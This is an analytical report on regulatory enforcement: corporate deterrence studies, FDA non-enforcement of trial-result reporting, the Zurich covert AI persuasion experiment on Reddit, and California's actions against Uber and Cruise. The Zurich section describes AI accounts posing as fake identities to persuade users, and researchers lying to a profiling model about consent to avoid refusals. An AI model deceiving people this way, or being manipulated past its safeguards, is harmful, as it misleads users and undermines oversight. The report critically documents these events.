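A study of water pollution data estimated that an extra dollar of enforcement prevented more than ten times as many violations when regulators spent it on infrequent violators rather than frequent ones. Frequent violators responded more strongly to a given increase in the expected penalty, but the cost of maintaining the threat against them outweighed this. The authorities were nonetheless directing more of their enforcement at frequent violators.

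This approach counts every violation equally, which makes sense for a regulator trying to limit the number of violations. It would be a poor guide if one frequent violator could cause a disaster. Shimshack and Ward did not claim that the tenfold difference would hold in other industries.

### Reviews of corporate punishment

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined studies from many industries and found much weaker effects. It covers 265 studies of laws, inspections and punishments aimed at companies or their managers. It reports many of the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and a positive number means less offending where there was more enforcement.

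Across ten studies of companies at a single point in time, punishment had an average correlation of 0.083 (95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18), which is compatible with no effect. Two studies that followed companies over time found a slight correlation in the opposite direction, −0.053, which was also not significant. Combinations of different measures did better, with a statistically significant average of 0.114 across six studies, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in offending.

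Less rigorous studies of punishment tended to report larger deterrent effects, particularly those that did not control for other differences between companies. This suggests that some of the apparent deterrence came from those differences.

These averages do not refute the findings on paper mills, because they mix price-fixing with pollution and workplace safety, and a strong effect in one industry can disappear in the total. A study that looks only at the fined company would also miss the effect on its neighbors, which was most of what Shimshack and Ward found. But the reviews are a good reason not to expect a 64 percent reduction from every fine.

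*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later review of 80 results from 58 studies, found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single approach with a significant effect on companies, and even that effect was inconsistent. Combinations of measures reduced offending more reliably. The review recommended combining regular inspections with education and cooperation.

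The evidence for combined measures is weaker than this advice suggests. In the 2014 review, the averages for these measures came only from studies that looked at one point in time, which cannot easily show whether enforcement came before the improvement. The research organization 3ie rates its confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review as high, but its confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review as low. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out the plan for an update, which 3ie lists as still in progress.

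The newest review, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), examined 33 studies that each covered at least five years. Some found that changes in the law or criminal penalties reduced reoffending, but others found that sanctions had little effect. Repeat offending was common, and a few companies committed a large share of the offenses. In a study of 567 Dutch companies under the rules for major industrial hazards, 11 percent accounted for about a third of the violations.

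One study of workplace safety found that companies with past violations were more likely to have later ones, but that companies also had fewer violations over time. Both can be true if the worst companies improve but stay worse than the rest. A regulator that only compared offenders with other companies would conclude that its sanctions had failed. If it only compared offenders with their own past, it could credit the sanctions for an improvement that had other causes.

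Kluin and colleagues also warned that regulators who find a serious violation usually return to see whether the company has fixed it, and may find other violations on the second visit. A company's record of repeat offenses therefore depends partly on how often inspectors come back.

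## Large fines that were not collected: late reporting of clinical-trial results

US law requires companies and universities that test drugs or medical devices to post the results of many of their trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year. Anyone can check whether they have done so, without an inspection. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day from those that don't comply. Thousands of trials have missed the deadline, but the FDA's records show no fines.

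A sponsor that posts its results late has broken a duty to report rather than exceeded a permission, since it may have run the trial exactly as the FDA and the IRB allowed. The case is still useful because violations are so easy to discover that a low *p* must come mainly from a low chance of punishment once they are discovered.

### The deadline and the daily fine

Congress created the duty to report results in 2007 but left so much doubt about which trials it covered that the government had to write a further rule, which took effect in January 2017. The duty applies to trials of FDA-regulated products, except the earliest and smallest trials. Under 15 percent of registered studies qualify, according to Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Sponsors generally have a year to report after researchers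 collect the last data on the trial's main outcome, but they can get longer if they are seeking approval for a new product or have another good reason.

The maximum fine rises with inflation. Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, give it as $14,724 per study per day. On paper, a year's delay could therefore cost

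365 × $14,724 = $5,374,260.

A university with ten such trials would owe almost $54 million.

However, after a sponsor misses the deadline, the FDA gives it two 30-day periods to comply before the daily fine starts. The FDA first sends a warning letter called a Pre-Notice. If the sponsor has not fixed the problem within 30 days, the FDA can publish a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which starts the second period. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) put the maximum at $10,000 for all the violations in a case, plus a daily fine that was then also $10,000.

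A sponsor could therefore be three years late, post its results 29 days after the Notice, and owe no daily fine. If it waited until day 130, it could owe 100 days of fines, or $1,472,400. To owe the full $5.4 million, it would have to ignore the Notice for about 13 months.

The FDA (2024) explained in a letter to campaigners that it must also prove the violation, and that the sponsor can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal twice, the second time to a federal court.

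### Hundreds of warnings and no fines

The FDA sent 58 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2021, according to RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*, which describes a study by Ramachandran and colleagues based on freedom-of-information requests. The total had reached 232 by spring 2026, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The average therefore rose from about seven a year in the first period to about 35 a year in the second.

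Formal Notices are much rarer. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight in July 2026. The column for fine amounts was empty for all eight.

| Recipient | Notice | FDA's response letter | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | April 27, 2021 | December 13, 2021 | 230 |
| Accuitis | July 26, 2021 | May 26, 2022 | 304 |
| Andrey Petrikovets | August 31, 2021 | December 20, 2021 | 111 |
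| Ocugen | April 15, 2022 | August 1, 2022 | 108 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | July 19, 2023 | November 22, 2023 | 126 |
| FADOI Foundation | December 19, 2024 | September 30, 2025 | 285 |
| Mezzion Pharma | January 28, 2026 | None listed | |
| Gina Mantia-Smaldone | No date listed | None listed | |

Every listed response came more than 100 days after the Notice, well beyond the 30 days that sponsors have. The sponsors were not necessarily late again, because the FDA may have taken months to check results that arrived on time. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

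The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) asked the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored a formal Notice. The FDA refused both requests because it preferred voluntary compliance to legal action, which takes a lot of time and money. It also said that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff must check non-public files by hand. It did agree to publish the Pre-Notices, and posted all existing ones in December 2023.

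### How many sponsors report on time

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first full check of compliance with the 2017 rule. The researchers applied the rule's criteria to every trial in the registry and excluded those that had permission to delay or whose records were too unclear to assess. That left 4,209 trials with results due by September 16, 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9 percent). Including late reports, the total was 2,686 (63.8 percent). The on-time rate had been flat since July 2018.

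The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. Federal agencies had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4 percent. But an overdue trial was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it.

These differences bear on a dispute about why sponsors miss the deadline. In 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a post by lawyers on FDA Law Blog, attributes most lapses to breakdowns in process. The lawyers' explanation fits universities, which have no share price to protect and still have a worse reporting record than companies. Makary's could explain some of the company trials that stay unreported, though some of those companies may have gone out of business.

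The FDA's first formal Notice, in April 2021, was a test of whether a public warning to one sponsor would change how others report. *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007 on Clinical Trial*, a consultancy's conference poster by Long and Fox, covers 13,914 trials with results due by September 2022. The share reported on time was 40.7 percent before the Notice and 42.3 percent after it. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but it is small, and the poster's data cannot separate the effect of the Notice from other changes, such as research recovering from the pandemic. By year, the on-time rate fell from 40.9 percent in 2021 to 37.5 percent in 2022, even though the FDA had by then sent more Notices.

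The newest figure comes from an internal analysis in which the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that were very likely covered by the reporting requirement and past their deadline. On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* noted that the FDA had not disclosed which years it examined.

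The table below also includes an older study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015), which looked at trials that ended between 2008 and 2012.

| Study | Trials | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Long and Fox | 13,914 | 41.5% | 73.5% |
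| FDA | Not given | Not given | 70.4% |

Reporting was clearly better after the 2017 rule, although the oldest study overstates the improvement because it included some trials that the law did not cover. George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's drug center, described two more recent studies in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*. He had co-written one of them, which also found improvement after 2017, particularly among NIH-funded trials, though many sponsors were still not complying. The share of trials with results reported, whether on time or late, should rise as late results arrive, so the figures since 2019 do not show that sponsors are reporting sooner.

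### What happened after a letter

Sponsors that received a Pre-Notice usually acted quickly. In Ramachandran's study, they took a median of 22 days to submit the missing results, according to RAPS. In December 2023, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90 percent of over 100 Pre-Notices had led sponsors to fix the problem. The FDA had resolved all five of the cases that reached a formal Notice.

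Califf was describing his own agency's work, and he had no comparison group. Some sponsors would have reported without a letter. DeVito and colleagues counted 964 trials that had reported late by September 2019, when the FDA had sent at most 58 Pre-Notices, so the great majority of those sponsors had reported without one. But UAEM found long delays between missed deadlines and the FDA's letters. If a sponsor reports nothing for a long time and then reports about three weeks after a letter, the letter is the most likely reason.

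A Pre-Notice can work without any history of fines because it singles out one sponsor among thousands, which makes a fine more likely. The sponsor now knows that the FDA is looking at its trial, and it can avoid a fine by posting results that it may already have. Acceleron, however, did not comply after a letter in July 2020, according to AGG's *I Know There Was Something I Forgot to Do*, and the FDA did not send the formal Notice until April 2021.

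None of these figures shows whether the same sponsors reported their next trial on time, so whether the violation recurred is unknown.

### The expected fine for everyone else

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, and Long and Fox put the figure at more than $45 billion by March 2023. But nobody owed this money, because the FDA would first have had to send formal Notices to thousands of sponsors and then win its cases.

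Late sponsors had little risk of being fined. In Long and Fox's data, 8,140 trials had missed the deadline, and the FDA had fined nobody. If every late trial had the same independent chance of a fine, that chance was at most about 1 in 2,700, at 95 percent confidence. Multiplying it by the $5,374,260 fine for a full year gives an expected penalty of at most about $2,000. But the chances are not really independent. If the FDA decided to start issuing fines, the risk would rise for every late sponsor at once, and this estimate would quickly be out of date.

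The letters therefore seem to have deterred the sponsors that received them, but had little effect on others. This fits the evidence from paper mills, where only fines had a detectable effect on neighboring mills. Nobody knows whether a first fine for late trial results would deter other sponsors, but testing this would cost little.

### The audit of the NIH

The NIH funds many of these trials and runs some itself. In August 2022, according to Keyes and colleagues, an Office of Inspector General audit concluded that the NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded met the reporting rules. The NIH promised more communication with researchers and "if needed, enforcement actions". By 2025 it had sent more than 300 letters about possible noncompliance to institutions that held its grants, more than all the Pre-Notices the FDA had sent since 2013. It is not known how many of the letters led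 to results. The NIH can also withhold grants, which a university may fear more than a fine, because nobody has paid one.

The FDA had avoided confronting other parts of the government. Federal agencies had the worst record, but according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Disclosure*, none of the FDA's first 58 Pre-Notices went to them, while 56 percent went to industry.

Universities did put more effort into reporting. Keyes and colleagues surveyed 162 academic organizations in 2023 and compared the answers with those from a survey in 2016 and 2017. The share with a policy on reporting results had risen from 35 to 68 percent, and the median staff time for registration and reporting had grown from 8 to 50 percent of a full-time job. The 2023 survey began only eight months after the audit, so the audit can explain little of the increase. Bad publicity probably helped, since the news site STAT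 had published the records of 40 institutions by name and later found large gains at those institutions.

The fine may also have had some effect inside universities. Administrators who handle trial reporting use the fine's annual inflation adjustment and the FDA's published letters to remind researchers of the possible penalties.

### What an AI regulator could take from this

The FDA could find out which trials were overdue, so secrecy does not explain the weak compliance. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a public tracker of overdue trials, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, and the FDA identified more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. The agency sometimes needs non-public files to confirm that the law covers a trial, but it has access to those files. It lacked enough staff to pursue the cases, or enough willingness to assign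 staff to them.

Some AI reporting duties are just as easy to check. Anyone can see when a frontier developer has not published a required safety framework. An unreported incident is much harder to notice, because outsiders may not know that anything happened. If a regulator did not punish the visible failures, developers would have little reason to fear punishment for the hidden ones, however high the maximum fines in AI laws are.

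Sponsors complied best when they needed something from the FDA. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials from before the 2007 law applied and for all 41 from afterwards, including the six that had not come out positive. A company that applies to sell a drug has to certify that it has met the reporting rules, so it has a strong reason to post its results before the FDA decides. This requirement may not explain all of the improvement, because these drugs were successful and companies are usually happy to publicize successful drugs. Still, an AI regulator could similarly refuse to consider a developer's next model until the developer had filed every overdue report on the last one, provided the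 law required permits as well as reports.

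## The University of Zurich's AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds online. In April 2024, an ethics committee at the university advised the researchers to follow the rules of the platform they used. That November, they began a four-month experiment on Reddit that broke those rules, in a forum whose members did not know they were part of it. The committee had much less leverage over the team than the FDA has over drug companies, which report their results when they need its approval for a product.

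### Thirty-four accounts on a debating forum

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing can award its author a "delta". The forum forbids undisclosed use of AI. The researchers created 34 accounts to post AI-written replies, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

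The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three methods:

- **Generic:** the language model saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalized:** the model also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's past posts.
- **Community-aligned:** the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, so that it would imitate the forum's style.

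For each post the system produced 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the winner. The researchers said they checked every comment for harm.

The researchers also lied to the model that did the profiling. They told it in its instructions that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They most likely did this because the model might otherwise have refused.

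Many of the replies contained invented life stories. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, and others as a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released with Reddit's permission, and found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43 percent of them.

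### What the committee had reviewed

Swiss law requires approval only for research on diseases or on how the human body is built and works, according to the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018). An experiment on the opinions of healthy people generally falls outside that law. The university offers its own review for such studies, which researchers may want because funders and publishers often ask for one. In the United States, by contrast, a federally funded study cannot begin without an IRB's approval.

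An ethics committee at the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the Reddit study. Under its rules of procedure (*Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich*, 2020), the committee examines projects when researchers ask it to and gives a positive, negative or conditional opinion. The rules contain no penalty for ignoring the committee.

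The Reddit study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debates about values, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

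The researchers disregarded the committee's advice not to break the forum's rules. They told nobody on the forum about the experiment until it was over, when they wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025. Their message cited an approval number and described the study as approved by the university's IRB, which gave the moderators no indication that the committee had advised against breaking the rules.

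### The switch to personal arguments

In their public post of April 26, preserved as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators also alleged that the committee had authorized "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched during the experiment to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without first consulting the committee. The researchers had pointed the moderators to a provision for group applications, which cover several studies whose details are not yet settled.

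That provision is too loose. Under the committee's rules, researchers "should" submit a change if it could turn a "no" on an ethics checklist into a less certain answer. The checklist includes questions about whether people will take part unknowingly and whether researchers will mislead them. For a secret experiment with bots, both answers would presumably have been "yes" from the start, so the researchers could have made the deception far more intrusive without changing either one.

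The researchers might still have had to change their answer to a question about psychological harm, since a bot posing as a rape survivor could upset an actual survivor. But profiling strangers from their old posts was a big enough change that they should have asked, regardless of what the checklist required. It is less clear whether the profiling produced the false life stories, as the moderators' account suggests it did. The released comments are not labeled by method, so an outsider cannot tell whether the personalized replies contained more false stories than the generic ones.

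The researchers therefore appear to have gone beyond the plan the committee reviewed. This was not strictly overreach, because they had not needed the committee's permission. Their clearest breach was of the rules of Reddit and the forum, which they had to accept to post there.

### The researchers' defense

The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They described the setting as ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. They also argued that telling users a comment came from an AI would have made the study unfeasible.

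People behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine, but the forum's members had asked for arguments from other people. Comments describing a made-up rape also gave them false evidence as well as an argument, and the researchers let these comments through when they checked for harm.

The researchers could have told the moderators about the study while keeping it secret from users. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, compared the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they begin. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she said she would have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing that let users withdraw their data. She admitted that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a therapist or a victim of abuse. The moderators have said they would have refused,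 so Hurst's condition would have stopped the study on this forum if the committee had been able to enforce it.

The moderators also noted that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its members. That method avoids the ethical problem but cannot show how a live conversation would have gone. A later field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), came closer to showing this by giving enrolled participants a chatbot for eight weeks. Some of the chatbots had instructions to argue covertly against the participant's position on universal basic income when the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

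A chatbot that someone has used for weeks differs from a stranger on a forum, so this experiment does not answer the Zurich team's exact question. But it weakens the claim that researchers can study hidden persuasion only by entering a community that forbids it.

### Who did what after the disclosure

The moderators complained to the university after hearing from the researchers in March. They wanted an apology, an internal review and a commitment to seek moderators' permission in future. They also asked the university to prevent publication.

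The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee had no legal authority to block publication, and the university told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal. By the time the public learned of the experiment, the university had finished with the complaint and the researchers were still free to publish.

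After the moderators' post on Saturday, April 26, the researchers kept pressing for publication, according to a press digest from the University of Lausanne. On Monday evening Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He announced that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. On Tuesday the university told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish.

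| Response | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bans on 21 accounts | Reddit's automatic spam filters | Did not end the experiment |
| Formal warning | University | No announced limit on future research |
| Opinion on publication | University | Left the researchers free to publish |
| Ban on all accounts | Reddit | Came after the experiment had ended |
| Legal demands | Reddit | Increased the pressure on the researchers; outcome unclear |
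| Decision not to publish | Researchers | Cost them the paper |

The university said the researchers made the decision voluntarily. The timing suggests that public anger and Reddit's threat influenced them more than the warning, which they had received before the moderators' post. The anger and the threat came within three days of each other, so their effects cannot be separated, and the university may also have pressed the researchers in private.

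Reddit's bans had much less effect. Its filters had already caught 21 of the 34 accounts as spam, apparently without anyone realizing that they belonged to an experiment. The moderators listed the other 13 as still active in April, more than a month after the researchers had collected their data, so the final ban came too late to stop the data collection.

Giving up the paper was a real loss for the academics, but only a partial one, because the draft had already circulated. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) linked to a saved copy when the researchers took theirs offline. News reports had also spread their main result, that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. The university and the moderators kept the researchers' names private, which protected them from harassment but also meant that a journal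 or future employer might never learn about the warning.

### A disputed responsibility and an unpublished inquiry

The university later argued that the study was not its responsibility. It told Swissinfo for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on the project when it took place.

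If the lead researcher was also the principal investigator who received the warning, the university was warning someone it no longer employed, so the warning could hardly affect that person's job. Even a committee with binding powers would have needed a rule on whether an approval ends when its holder leaves. A regulator that licensed AI developers would need the same rule for a project that moved to another company.

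The university promised to investigate the events and its review process, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published any findings. The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users. At the time, she had not opened a formal investigation and first had to work out whether the university or individuals were responsible. The contents list of her office's 2025 report, on datenschutz.ch, has no entry on the case, though she may have looked into it without reporting on it separately.

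The committee also promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before experiments, but its written rules have changed less than that suggests. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), guidance dated five months after the scandal, still allows group applications for up to four years and lets researchers judge whether a change needs another review. It requires anyone who collects data covertly to explain any deception immediately afterwards and obtain written consent to use the data. On Reddit, that would have meant contacting people across more than 1,500 threads, though it is unclear whether the same requirement applied in 2024.

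By spring 2026 the checklist included a question about platforms with their own norms. According to the notes to the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), research on such platforms often calls for cooperation with a community's representatives. But researchers do not always have to follow local rules if they can justify departing from them, and if they answer "yes" to the question, applying to the committee is only "recommended". The Reddit team had offered this kind of justification. The committee may be stricter in practice than on paper, but it is unknown whether the university's researchers have ignored its advice again since then.

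### The hold the committee did have

The committee could not order the researchers to stop, but it had given them an opinion they needed, because many publishers want proof of ethical approval before they print a study on people. If the researchers had changed the study without a new review, the committee could have told them that its opinion no longer covered the work. A journal that asked for proof of approval would then have had good reason to reject the paper.

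The committee's guidance now supports this approach. The committee registers group applications on the condition that no later change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes", and the University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) rules out retroactive registration. The committee's duty of confidentiality might have limited what it could tell a journal directly, though the university disclosed the committee's advice once reporters asked. The university instead used its influence to defend the researchers' freedom to publish.

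Advice backed only by a journal's requirements would do little to restrain a company, which could secretly test persuasive bots to improve a product and profit from the results without publishing them. It might never tell the forum. The company would still need Reddit accounts, so Reddit could ban it or sue, but only after discovering the experiment. Reddit learned of the Zurich experiment only after the researchers had admitted to it.

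## Driverless-car permits in California: Uber in 2016 and Cruise in 2023

Companies that test driverless cars on California's public roads need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can take it away. By contrast, the Zurich researchers could disregard their ethics committee because they had never needed its permission. California adopted its first testing rules in 2014, and few other AI developers have worked under a permit system for so long.

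In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, and the DMV had them off the road within a week. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits but lost them in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company failed to tell the DMV about the dragging. Strictly speaking, neither company exceeded its authorization, since Uber had none and Cruise's permit covered driverless cars on San Francisco's streets. Cruise instead broke its duties to run safe cars and to be truthful about them.

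### Three permits and a second regulator

The DMV issues three kinds of permit, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB on a later Uber crash. A basic testing permit requires a trained operator in the car who either controls or actively monitors it. A driverless testing permit lets the company remove the operator if it monitors the cars remotely and has already tested them extensively in conditions like those on the road. A deployment permit opens the cars to the public and is the only one that lets the company charge for rides.

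The company also has to tell the DMV its cars' "operational design domain", meaning the conditions they can drive in, such as particular areas, types of road and weather. This domain resembles a study protocol because it fixes in advance what the permit covers. A car that drove itself outside this domain would clearly be overreaching.

A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. The two agencies have overlapping jurisdiction, as the San Francisco City Attorney noted in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city had earlier asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before letting the services expand.

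According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies had the lowest tier of permit, which allows testing with an operator, but only six had received a permit to test without one.

### Uber's week in San Francisco

Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars on December 14, 2016, with an operator in the driver's seat and an engineer beside them. In its launch post, Uber acknowledged the debate over whether it needed a testing permit and said it had concluded that it did not. The DMV told Uber the same day that the service was illegal and "must cease", in a letter reprinted in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016).

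Uber argued that its cars did not meet California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle. The law defined one as a vehicle with technology that can drive it without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving program, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that Uber's cars could not do this because an operator had to watch them at all times. He compared them to Teslas using Autopilot, which needed no permit. He added that the DMV had known about Uber's cars for more than a month and had not explained how they differed from Teslas.

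This argument fails because the basic testing permit exists for cars that a person has to watch. It requires an operator who controls or monitors the car. If monitoring took a car outside the rules, hardly any company testing with an operator would have needed a permit, yet at least 23 others, including Tesla, had one by the following March, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). The price can't have deterred Uber, since the permit cost $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*.

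On December 16, Uber again refused to stop (Fortune, 2016). The state's lawyers wrote to Levandowski that day, asking Uber to remove the cars immediately (California Attorney General, *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, 2016). A court case over the definition could have taken months, with the cars on the road throughout.

Uber had no test permit for the DMV to suspend, so on December 21, 2016, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber stopped testing the same day. CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016) reports that the DMV said it had issued the registrations improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles. An unregistered car may not use public roads, whatever its software can do, so the DMV did not have to settle whether Uber's cars met the legal definition of autonomous.

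This was extremely fast compared with the research cases. The New York State Psychiatric Institute, for example, kept most of its studies running for almost two years after a participant's suicide. The DMV imposed no fine and invited Uber to apply for a permit. A regulator that wants to stop an unauthorized AI system may likewise do better by withholding something the developer needs than by arguing over whether the system meets a legal definition.

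### Arizona and the crash in Tempe

Uber trucked its cars to Arizona, which required no special permit. In March 2017 it told reporters that it was preparing to apply for a California permit and had two cars back in San Francisco, driven manually in the meantime. The DMV granted the permit that month.

There is no finding that Uber tested without a permit in California again. But Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of Uber, alleged in a complaint to the DMV that Otto, a self-driving truck company Uber bought in 2016, had also tested illegally on the state's roads.

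On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking at her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely reviewed the footage.

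The San Francisco dispute did not cause this crash. It had ended 15 months earlier, and by the time of the crash Uber had permission to test in California and could have done more of its testing there. California's rules might not have saved Herzberg either, because the state's basic permit did not require a second operator. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Arizona had not asked Uber for an application, so no official had reviewed the company's plans for keeping operators attentive.

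The sequence shows that when one state stops a test on its own roads, the company can continue it elsewhere. A company that can leave loses only the smaller of *F*, the penalty in the earlier formula, and *M*, the cost of moving, including any loss from working in a less desirable place. If a shutdown would cost a company $50 million but moving would cost $2 million, its effective penalty is $2 million, and raising *F* to $500 million would not increase it. A state can raise *M* only by controlling something the company can't take with it, such as access to customers. Uber did come back for a permit, which suggests that it considered San Francisco worth the trouble of applying.

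Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the state did not close the gap in its oversight. It left the rules unchanged for other developers, who as of November 2019 could still test there exactly as Uber had.

Uber changed much more than Arizona did. When it resumed testing on public roads, in Pennsylvania in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept to 25 mph and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It also set up a separate safety department and let the car brake in emergencies. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problems. Pennsylvania did not require a permit, but Uber and every other company testing there applied for one because they valued the state's approval. As at Penn after Jesse Gelsinger's death, the effect of the suspension is hard to separate from that of the death and the publicity. Uber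 let its California permit lapse after the crash, got a new one in 2020 and sold the self-driving business that December.

### What Cruise showed the DMV

On October 2, 2023, at about 9:30 p.m., a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

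Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, received it on October 13 and suspended the company on October 24.

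Cruise disputed that it had hidden anything. A law firm it hired concluded in January 2024 that employees had meant to inform officials by playing the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. Even by this account, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, the detail most damaging to the company, at a meeting about the crash. Cruise later admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

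The DMV suspended Cruise on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented information about their safety. Either ground would have been enough under the regulations. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) announces the suspension of both driverless permits, for testing and for deployment, with no end date. To have the permits reinstated, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. It could request a hearing within five days, but the request would not delay the suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit.

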